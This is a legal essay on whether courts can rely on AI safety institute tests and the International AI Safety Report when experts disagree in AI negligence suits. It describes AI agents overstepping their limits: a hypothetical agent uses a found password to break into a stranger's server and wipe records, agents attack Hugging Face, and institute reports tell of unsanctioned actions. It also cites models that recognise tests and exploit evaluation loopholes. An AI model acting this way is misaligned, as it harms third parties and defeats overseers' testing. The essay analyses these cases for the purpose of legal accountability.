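# Government AI safety institutes and international scientific assessments as expert authority in court

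## What a court must decide when AI safety experts disagree

Government AI safety institutes and international scientific panels publish findings on what advanced AI models can do and how they fail. The best known sources are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models for the British government; its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); and the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific literature by a panel of researchers, backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Their intended readers are mainly governments and developers, not judges. But lawsuits over AI have begun to depend on the questions these sources cover, and a judge who faces two paid experts may want a source that neither side hired. The obvious candidate is an official finding, meaning any published conclusion of a government body or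 government-backed scientific panel.

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on its own, for tidying up corporate databases. The agent runs into a locked file. It finds a password left on a public website, logs in to the server of a haulage firm that has never dealt with the developer, and deletes two years of delivery records. The firm sues the developer. The firm's expert testifies that the testing was inadequate, because the developer never watched the agent work with a live internet connection on a task it could not finish by permitted means. The developer's expert testifies that the tests matched what leading companies ran that year, and that no available test would reliably have brought out this behaviour. The court must give judgment even though two experts who know the field disagree.

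Similar disputes have reached the Californian courts. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, the state alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, involved hundreds of agents and was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The state sues under its unfair competition and nuisance statutes, not in negligence, but foreseeability and the adequacy of testing also matter in negligence cases. Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that a public interest law group had already sued over the same attack in September. Anthropic, a rival developer, was meanwhile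 warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

### The elements of negligence

Negligence is carelessness for which the law requires compensation. The claimant must prove that the defendant, here the AI developer, owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of loss. The standard of proof is "more likely than not". If the evidence on an essential point is evenly balanced, the claimant loses, so an expert disagreement that the court cannot resolve on such a point favours the developer.

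For England and Wales, the fullest attempt to apply these elements to AI is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. The taskforce is an industry-led group with government backing. Its statements are not binding, but courts have widely cited its earlier ones on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who sat on the expert group for the AI statement. Whittaker adds that very few AI liability cases have yet come to court.

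Duty concerns whether the defendant had to take care towards the claimant. California starts from a broad duty. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the state's Civil Code as making every person responsible for injuries caused by a want of ordinary care or skill. English judges extend duties by analogy with decided cases. On Whittaker's summary of the taskforce's view, the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build products) will mostly escape liability for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Duty also depends on the type of loss. The law firm HSF Kramer explains in its account of the draft statement that, for purely economic loss, English law requires a special relationship in which one party has assumed responsibility to the other.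 The haulage firm and the developer are strangers, so the firm would want to argue that a wiped server is damaged property and not merely lost business.

Breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of care that the law requires of a person in the defendant's position. The two experts disagree on this point. Mandagere (2026) reports in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the taskforce expects industry guidance and expert evidence to serve as a "useful yardstick", but also accepts that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure genuinely difficult to predict. American courts have no single federal benchmark. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, expects them to work out the standard from industry practice, voluntary frameworks, expert testimony and the defendant's own internal policies. A company's public promise to follow best practice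 may also be used against it.

Causation usually depends on whether the loss would have happened anyway (the "but for" test). The haulage firm has to show that proper testing would have exposed the behaviour and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the agent back. This is hard to prove because nobody ran those tests, and even the developer may not be able to explain how the system works. If the developer should have kept logs and did not, an English judge may interpret the claimant's evidence generously. Experts can also run simulations that compare different inputs or safeguards, an option that A&O Shearman's *AI liability* highlights from the taskforce's statement.

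Causation has a second, legal part, which asks whether a later event broke the chain between the carelessness and the loss. The developer might argue that the agent acted by itself. Under section 1714.46 in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not use the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, but may still present evidence on causation and foreseeability. The English taskforce reaches a similar conclusion from existing law. It thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, as quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

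Much therefore depends on foreseeability. The claimant generally has to show only that a reasonable developer would have anticipated harm of the same general type, not that anyone could have predicted this agent, this password and this server. Och points out that claimants can cite widely recognised categories of AI risk to show this. Because harm that was unforeseeable one year may be foreseeable the next, as Och also points out, the date of a published warning can decide a case.

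### When competent people disagree

English civil courts almost always try negligence claims without a jury, so the judge must decide how to treat disagreement between experts. The governing case for doctors is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A psychiatric patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. The hospital had given him no muscle relaxant, and doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use one. The case still had a jury in 1957, and Mr Justice McNair directed it that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if another body of opinion takes the opposite view. The jury found for the hospital.

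Under the Bolam test, a court does not have to decide which school of thought is right. A defendant who can point to a responsible body of opinion, even a minority one, is not in breach of duty. Critics thought this let a profession judge its own conduct.

The House of Lords qualified the test forty years later in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority*. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, suffered catastrophic brain damage in hospital when his breathing failed and his heart stopped. The hospital admitted that the doctor should have come when the nurses called her. She said that she would not have intubated him even if she had come, so her absence made no difference. The court therefore had to decide whether failing to intubate him would have been negligent. Five experts said that any competent doctor would have intubated, and three said that intubation would have been wrong given his symptoms.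 The trial judge did not prefer either group, and the family lost at every level. But Lord Browne-Wilkinson (1997) held that a judge may reject a body of expert opinion that has no logical basis. The experts must have weighed the risks and benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. He expected judges to reject expert opinion this way very seldom.

Under Bolitho, if the developer's expert defends a testing method that a government institute has shown to miss the very failure at issue, the claimant has grounds for saying that the defence does not withstand logical analysis. Without such a finding or similar evidence, a judge with no training in machine learning would be taking a risk in calling a qualified expert illogical.

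It is unsettled whether the Bolam test applies to AI developers. McNair's direction refers to "some special skill or competence", as the case comment *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998) records, and English courts have applied the test well beyond medicine, including to solicitors and architects. Building and testing an AI model plainly takes special skill. But AI development has no licensing body or common training, and its practices change within months, so it is hard to say who would make up the responsible body of opinion. Four competing companies are not obviously a profession. The developer also has no client relationship with the haulage firm. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce's statement distinguishes what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done from what a reasonable body of the profession would have done, and keeps the second test for professionals. The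 examples are mostly people who use AI in their work. The answer is firmer for clinicians, as Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that Bolam still applies to them.

If Bolam governs, it is enough for the developer that a responsible group of testers would have passed the agent. Under the ordinary test, the judge hears the same witnesses but decides for herself what reasonable testing required. In either case, Bolam does not resolve disputed facts. The judge must find on the evidence whether a given test would have caught the behaviour, however many respectable experts support each side.

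American law handles the matter through custom, the usual practice of a trade. In the leading case, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale blew up off New Jersey and two of the barges sank. The government weather bureau at Arlington had broadcast forecasts of strengthening winds, but the tugs' radio sets, which belonged to the masters personally, were not working. The owners argued in effect that tugs did not generally carry receivers. Judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held them liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care, but that a whole trade may lag behind, and "Courts must in the end say what is required". There was also no settled custom, since some tugs had sets and some did not. Hand thought that where practice is divided, a court can at least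 say that those who adopted the device were right.

The developer's best point in the haulage case, that its tests matched those of leading companies, would therefore count as evidence in an American court but would not decide the case. The industry's habits may also fail to impress a jury. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that testing organisations such as METR have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. If even one or two competitors had run the live-internet test, the claimant could also cite Hand's remark about divided practice.

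American courts defer more to doctors, whose professional custom commonly sets the standard of care, but a court can still find that custom inadequate. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for omitting a glaucoma test that their profession did not routinely give to patients under 40. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* lists *Helling* among the later decisions citing Hand.

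### What an official finding could prove

Suppose a government institute had reported, a year before the deletion, that agents facing a blocked task sometimes use passwords they come across. The haulage firm could use that report in four ways.

The report could show notice, meaning that the developer knew or should have known of the danger. It can do so even if it is incorrect, as long as the developer had read it or a careful developer would have. Claimants can also prove notice from a company's own records and conduct. The September suit against OpenAI takes this approach, alleging that the company knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

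The firm could also offer the report on the standard of care, as evidence of what a reasonable developer would have tested. The report would need to contain more for this purpose, because a finding that a danger exists does not by itself show which precautions are worth their cost, and an institute that describes a test has not necessarily told anyone to run it.

The report might help to show general causation, which means that agents of this type can do what the firm says this one did. That would still leave open whether this agent did it and whether better testing would have prevented the loss.

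Finally, the report could establish the state of knowledge at a given date, meaning what the field as a whole had worked out, rather than what had reached this defendant, which is a question of notice. Developers will often want this evidence more than claimants do. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed after an anaesthetic became contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass containers. The hospital was not liable because the profession did not know of the risk at the time of the injuries in 1947, and Lord Denning warned against looking at a 1947 accident through 1954 spectacles. An official review that described a behaviour as unobserved or poorly understood in the relevant month would support a similar defence for an AI company.

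### How much authority a finding could have

A court can also give a finding more or less authority. From the weakest treatment to the strongest:

1. The court excludes it, and whoever decides the facts may not take it into account.
2. The court admits it only to show notice. A jury may conclude that the developer had a warning, but may not treat the warning as true on the strength of the document.
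3. An expert witness relies on it. The witness's opinion is the evidence, and the other side can cross-examine the witness about how well the finding supports it.
4. The court admits it as evidence in itself. The judge or jury may accept what it says and weigh it against everything else.
5. The court presumes it correct unless the opposing party rebuts it.
6. The finding binds the court, and contrary evidence on the point no longer counts.

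The rule against hearsay separates the second treatment from the fourth. It restricts the use of statements made outside court to prove that what they say is true. The step from the fourth to the fifth would matter most to the haulage firm. As ordinary evidence, a favourable report adds weight to the firm's side, but the firm still loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the report creates a presumption on a disputed point, the developer has to disprove that point. Judges normally need authority from a statute or an established legal doctrine to give a report presumptive or binding force, however impressive they find it.

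A court can treat the same document differently for different uses, and the document's accuracy may matter for one use and hardly at all for another. For example, Hand conceded that even the evening Arlington broadcast "scarcely foretold" a gale of the force that came, so it was poor evidence as a prediction of that storm. But the court was asking what prudent masters would have done had they heard it, and it had unusually good evidence on that question from outside the case. Four other tows had put in to shelter, and the masters who testified had received the morning forecast or something like it. Hand called this the opinion of "impartial experts", of a kind that courts do not often get.

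## What the UK institute, the US centre and the International AI Safety Report publish

In the International AI Safety Report and the publications of UK AISI and CAISI, a lawyer for the haulage firm would find a lot about what AI models can do, some material on how to measure it, and very little about how much testing a developer owes to third parties.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded UK AISI in November 2023, the month it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper laid before Parliament, ministers gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It would test advanced systems, do safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and the public. It is a research organisation inside a government department, and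 no Act of Parliament established it.

The UK government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025. According to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, the institute would stop working on bias and free speech and concentrate on cybersecurity and crime. Its current research also covers how reliably AI systems behave as intended and how they influence people. UK AISI says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. Leading developers let it test their models before release.

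UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to new models or disclosure of incidents, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The law may change. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers promised to consider AI measures as part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that the government had tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms.

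UK AISI would probably never test an agent like the one in the haulage case, because it concentrates on the most advanced general-purpose models and a database-tidying agent is a product built on one. An official test is therefore likely to concern the underlying model, and the firm would have to show that the finding also applies to a product with its own instructions, tools and permissions.

According to its founding paper, the UK institute is not a regulator, does not aim to designate any system as "safe", and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. techUK (2024), a trade body, described the institute's tests as early warnings and quoted its phrase "supplementary layer of oversight". In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on research into more than 30 systems, UK AISI warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast or as a comparison of particular models or developers,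 and accepts that its tests do not capture every factor behind real-world impact. Yet in the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), officials promised a "clear, authoritative picture" of what these systems can do, so lawyers on opposing sides could each quote the same government.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's standards agency. The government set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after an October 2023 executive order on AI. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. He charged it with writing guidelines on AI security and helping industry develop voluntary standards (CAISI, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026).

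The US centre's latest change of name follows an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which tells the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although its published model tests mostly carry the older name. A judge who sees "SI system" in one of its newer documents should read it as "AI system", not as a finding by officials that the system is superhuman.

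CAISI's current mission statement describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research on commercial systems. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and represents US interests abroad. The statement gives no budget or staff numbers, and it does not empower the centre to approve models, certify them or demand access to them.

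### Tests of named models

Between them, the three bodies publish tests of named models, guidance on practice, and reviews of the literature. A court has reason to distinguish these, because a model test is experimental evidence about one product, guidance bears on what careful people do, and a review bears on what the field knew at a given date.

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) ran a typical model test, measuring how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, trailed the best American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its numerical parameters and run it, so CAISI could test it on cloud hardware without the developer's help. CAISI used nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks are not public, which matters because a model can do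 well on public tasks just because they were in its training data. CAISI chose the benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from exam statistics called item response theory. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

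pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance. CAISI then found the values of θ and δ that best fitted the observed successes and failures. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each give or take 28 points. Since every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, the American model's odds are more than ten times higher.

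CAISI's main finding was that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged American models by about eight months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked level with American models only two months old. The gap also depended heavily on the task. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, while on one mathematics competition both scored 96%.

CAISI reports the limits of its results in footnotes. It estimated DeepSeek's cybersecurity score from a subset of the tasks. It notes that its scores on one well-known programming benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, in the software around the model and in the computing budget. Opposing experts would have room to dispute such scores in litigation, because the same model can score differently on the same test depending on who sets it up. Even a perfectly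 reliable figure for the lag would not show whether anyone had taken reasonable care.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is closer to the haulage dispute because it concerns breaking into computers. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave the model ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack once. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine for running web code. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any code it chose, while the leading models did so on 20 of the 41 on average.

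The two institutes call these results preliminary. They ran only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and the overall cyber score comes from a single benchmark. They tested the American models with the public versions' safeguards switched off. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately included an attack route. The institutes therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems "when directed to do so and given initial network access".

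The haulage firm complains that nobody directed the agent to break in. Evaluators distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its propensity (how likely it is to do it). A capability test can help with general causation, but the firm would rather have evidence of propensity for foreseeability.

UK AISI has started to publish reports of unsanctioned behaviour by AI models. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on. The institute also disclosed that, during one of its routine cyber tests, agents had taken sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it published an investigation of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had behaved in that way.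 These publications would help the firm most if they came out before its records were lost.

### Guidance on practice

A court that wants to know what a careful developer does will look first for guidance, much of which is still in draft. NIST invited comments until the end of March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a document about benchmark testing. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced the document, described its contents as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary, and said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NIST followed in August with a broader evaluation framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). A third draft, open for comment until February 2027, covers uplift, meaning how far an AI system improves a person's ability to carry out a task. The centre has also issued practices for responding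 to incidents during training and testing, a subject related to the Hugging Face attack.

The document with the widest official backing comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the United Kingdom coordinates it in 2026.

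Members first published a list of points on which they agreed, in February 2026. As UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out, there were eight. Evaluators should:

- state their objectives before they start;
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- decide whether they are measuring a model's best performance or its ordinary performance, and set up the test accordingly;
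- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- give estimates of uncertainty and design tests that carry over to real use;
- consider other languages and cultures.

The members also listed five questions they had not settled, including how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it. The haulage firm is suing over a system, so a developer that did its testing in early 2026 could fairly point out that specialists from ten governments had not yet agreed on a method.

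In July the network turned its points into a working document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). It covers only how an outside evaluator should run an automated test of a language model using existing benchmarks. In an automated test, software, often another AI model, marks the answers. The members based their advice on their own work and on existing guidance, mainly the NIST draft, and ran no experiments for it.

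The evaluator first defines what the test should measure and checks that the chosen benchmark measures it. The next step is elicitation, adjusting prompts and settings until the model shows what it can do. Tuning prompts on the same questions that produce the final score inflates the result, so the network recommends dividing the questions into non-overlapping sets. As a rule of thumb, two to five questions are for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final score. The evaluator does small trial runs before the full one, keeps complete logs, compares a sample of the automatic marks with human judgement, and reads transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognised the test.

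An expert witness could use these steps as a checklist for attacking or defending a company's test reports. They would add little to the haulage case, because the document does not cover the interpretation of results, tests of propensity, attempts to break safeguards, or tests of agents. The network does think that many of its practices apply to agents too. It wrote the document for third-party evaluators, so a developer can say that the document was not meant for developers.

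Each side could still quote the network's guidance. The network suggests disabling internet access where a test does not need it, which seems to support the developer's decision to test offline. But it also advises evaluators to reproduce the conditions of actual use as far as is practical, and this agent had a live internet connection when in use. The claimant has the stronger argument, because the advice about internet access is meant to stop models from cheating on a scored test by looking up the answers, and the firm's expert wanted to observe conduct.

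Recent publications are closing the gaps. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Singapore's institute has published advice on testing whole systems in realistic environments, and that the network's next best practices will focus particularly on agents. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) sets out the practices that the institute thinks developers most urgently need. Each publication weakens a developer's argument that no accepted method existed.

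### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a review of the science that involves no testing and needs no access to models. Countries at the Bletchley Park summit agreed to the review, and the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The report has no basis in a treaty or statute. UK AISI provides the secretariat together with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, so a court should hesitate before counting the report and UK AISI as two wholly separate sources. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Two shorter "key updates" came out in October and November 2025, the first on capabilities and their implications for risk and the second on safeguards and risk management.

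More than 30 people write the International AI Safety Report, under Bengio, two lead writers and the chapter leads. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to an advisory panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, a set of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers for 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, any of which could become a defendant.

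None of these readers has a veto. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that the writing team considers the comments and incorporates them "where appropriate", that it had full discretion over the content, and that the chair bears ultimate responsibility. Governments approve the wording of the summaries of UN climate assessments, but not the wording of this report. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback and endorses no policy. According to the disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government. A barrister would therefore be wrong to tell a judge that 30 countries had agreed on a sentence in the report, because those countries only nominated people who had the chance to object to it.

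The International AI Safety Report 2026 summarises published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. It says that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. It also reports that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Such figures quickly become outdated. By May 2026, UK AISI was reporting that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every few months.

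The International AI Safety Report contains no policy recommendations. It now covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and omits subjects that the 2025 edition covered, such as bias, privacy and copyright. A claimant with a discrimination case would need the 2025 edition or another source.

In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues use ordinary words to express how confident they are. They call the misuse of AI-generated content for fraud and blackmail well documented, but add that systematic data on its frequency and severity remain limited. They consider it "plausible" that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. For this edition they also drew on forecasting research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to give policymakers more specific scenarios. When experts differ, this style lets the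 writers set out the range of possibilities without choosing between them. That is reasonable in advice to governments, but a civil court cannot tell from "plausible" whether a claim is more likely than not.

The report's warning about safety testing bears directly on the haulage case. Bengio and colleagues write that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often "distinguish between test settings and real-world deployment" and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so "dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment". The developer would cite this in support of its expert, who testified that no available test would reliably have exposed the behaviour. The firm would answer that, from February 2026, every developer had a public warning that a clean test result proves little, and should have limited the agent's permissions or watched it more closely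 after release. Both uses are legitimate, the developer's on causation and the state of knowledge and the firm's on notice.

UK AISI has also given its own opinion on the state of the field in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), a four-page letter dated 29 November. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. In the transcript published in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the institute describes evidence that AI is speeding up AI development, and calls it "highly uncertain" how far this will go. The letter is very strong evidence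 of what the British government knew on 29 November. As evidence that a particular safety method was inadequate, it is a good deal weaker than a test report whose methods an expert can examine.

The UN General Assembly created a review body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by resolution in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the Assembly asked them for an annual summary report that informs policy without prescribing it. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their focus partly to complement the panel, which covers broader concerns such as human rights, fairness and privacy. The panel's mandate comes from UN member states, a more formal origin than a commission from a summit host. But its task is also to synthesise existing research, so a court would have to treat its reports as literature reviews.

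## Three positions on how much weight courts should give official science

Courts have complained about hired experts for about as long as they have used them. Haack (2003), in *Trials & tribulations*, quotes the US Supreme Court's 1858 remark that opposing expert opinions "may be obtained in any amount". Even honest experts can favour the side that hires them. Saks (2023) cites an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than did those who believed they were working for the defence.

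An official finding seems to avoid this problem, since nobody wrote it for either side. But lawyers and scholars disagree about how far a court should rely on one. Some would have courts defer to the expert community's view and accept official reports as proof of that view. Others would treat a finding as one piece of evidence for witnesses to explain and attack. A third group would limit courts' reliance on such findings, because officials write them to settle policy questions and the parties usually cannot cross-examine the authors.

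### Deference to the expert community

*The Consensus Rule* (Cheng, 2022) makes the fullest case for deference. Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt, starts from a problem that Learned Hand described in 1901. A court calls experts because the judge and jury do not know the subject, but when the experts disagree, the same judge and jury must decide who is right. Hand wondered how jurors could choose between statements based on experience "confessedly foreign in kind to their own".

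Since *Daubert* (1993), federal judges have had to screen expert testimony for reliability before a jury hears it. Cheng thinks this only moves the problem of evaluating experts from the jury to the judge. In *Rosen v. Ciba-Geigy* (1996), the appeals judge Richard Posner, a former law professor, upheld the exclusion of testimony from a former chief of cardiology at the University of Chicago, who had linked a nicotine patch to a heart attack. Cheng asks whether anyone would let the cardiologist correct Posner on the law.

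Cheng, following the legal scholars Joseph Miller and Ronald Allen, says a court can either learn enough from the expert to decide for itself or defer. He argues that a trial doesn't allow enough time for the first option to work. In experiments he cites, judges admitted expert evidence at the same rate whether or not the underlying study was valid. Mock jurors noticed a missing control group but overlooked subtler faults, such as an outside factor that could explain the result. Choosing between two specialists on the substance also arguably requires knowing more than either of them.

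Scott Brewer, a legal philosopher at Harvard, argued in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998) that when laypeople choose between experts by consistency, demeanor or credentials, the choice is often arbitrary even when it happens to be correct. Competent experts on both sides will usually pass a check for contradictions. Lawyers pick and prepare witnesses with demeanor in mind. In a serious case both sides hire experts with good credentials, and it takes some knowledge of the field to say which credentials matter. Brewer concluded that litigants are entitled to a better-grounded decision, which he called intellectual due process. His solution was to give the decision to someone who has both scientific training and legal authority.

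Cheng would keep the lay jury but ask it whether the scientific community believes that drug A causes disease X, rather than whether it does. He argues that answering this takes no scientific judgement, because it is a question about what a group of people think. It also corrects for the way parties choose witnesses, since each side looks for experts at the extremes and the community's view is closer to an average. He would write this into a new Rule 702A of the Federal Rules of Evidence, under which, if the relevant scientific community believes a specialised fact, "then that fact is established accordingly".

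Under this rule, only the community's belief would bind the court, and an official report would be evidence of that belief. Cheng lists consensus statements by expert organisations, including the reports of the US National Research Council and the UN's climate panel, among the best evidence. Experts could still testify for each side, but they would testify about where their field stands. If no reasonable jury could deny that a consensus exists, the judge could declare the fact established, and an appeal court could make that a precedent that would hold until the science changed.

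Cheng counts a position as the consensus if reasonable experts agree that it is their community's, even if some experts dissent. A bare majority is not enough. If the field is divided, the jury decides as it does now, but it should pick one of the established schools of thought and not invent its own. Cheng admits that this may be little better than tossing a coin, but he does not want a divided field to defeat the claimant automatically, as it usually would under the Bolam test.

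The rule covers only facts. Cheng says that whether a manufacturer could have known of a danger from the existing data is a factual question, but whether it was negligent, or should have tested more, involves value judgements that jurors are competent to make. In the haulage case, then, the court would defer to the field's view, if it had one, on whether any available test could have exposed the agent's behaviour, but not on whether the developer should have paid for that test.

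Communities of experts are sometimes wrong. For years doctors dismissed the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and the scientists who proposed it later won a Nobel Prize. Cheng replies that most maverick theories turn out to be wrong and that a jury cannot identify the exceptions. He would also have courts defer to expert communities that look unsound to outsiders. Under his rule, courts would have kept accepting handwriting experts after law professors attacked their methods in 1989. They would have stopped deferring only when a wider scientific controversy broke out, which happened no later than 2009, when the National Research Council published a report. Defendants could therefore have faced this testimony for up to 20 years after the professors' critique.

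### Weighing the finding as evidence

The legal scholar Tony Ward, whose objection Cheng quotes, holds that judges and jurors must reach verdicts on their own understanding of the evidence. A verdict that only adopts the experts' belief might be more accurate, but the court could not justify it in the way expected under the constitution. Cheng replies that American juries give no reasons. That reply does not apply to an English judge sitting alone, who must explain why one expert's evidence was better than another's. She could say she followed the consensus, but the losing side would reasonably want to know why the consensus was right about its case.

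Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer who writes about scientific evidence, defends the screening of experts in Schachtman Law's *Further Thoughts on Cheng’s Consensus Rule*. He points out that four Supreme Court decisions and a major revision of Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, rely on such screening. In Schachtman Law's *Consensus Rule*, he adds that if lay ignorance is the problem, one might as well imagine taking complex science away from lay people altogether. He means this as a jibe, but Brewer proposed something close to it.

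In 2000, Beecher-Monas took up Brewer's phrase "intellectual due process" but drew a different lesson. She argued that many judges deny litigants such due process by neglecting the science and relying on convenient rules with little scientific basis, so that they reject uncontroversial evidence and admit baseless evidence. Unlike Cheng, who argues that judges are unable to assess scientific evidence, she criticizes them for doing it badly.

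Some of Cheng's critics accept part of his argument. Evans, a social scientist at Cardiff University, would keep a pretrial hearing at which the judge uses reasoning about consensus to decide which experts may testify and how much weight their testimony should carry. Evans and his colleague Harry Collins wrote much of the work on expertise that Cheng uses to show what lay people cannot judge. In *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* (Caudill, Collins and Evans, 2024), they and a law professor call Cheng's proposal one of the most constructive critiques of the *Daubert* system.

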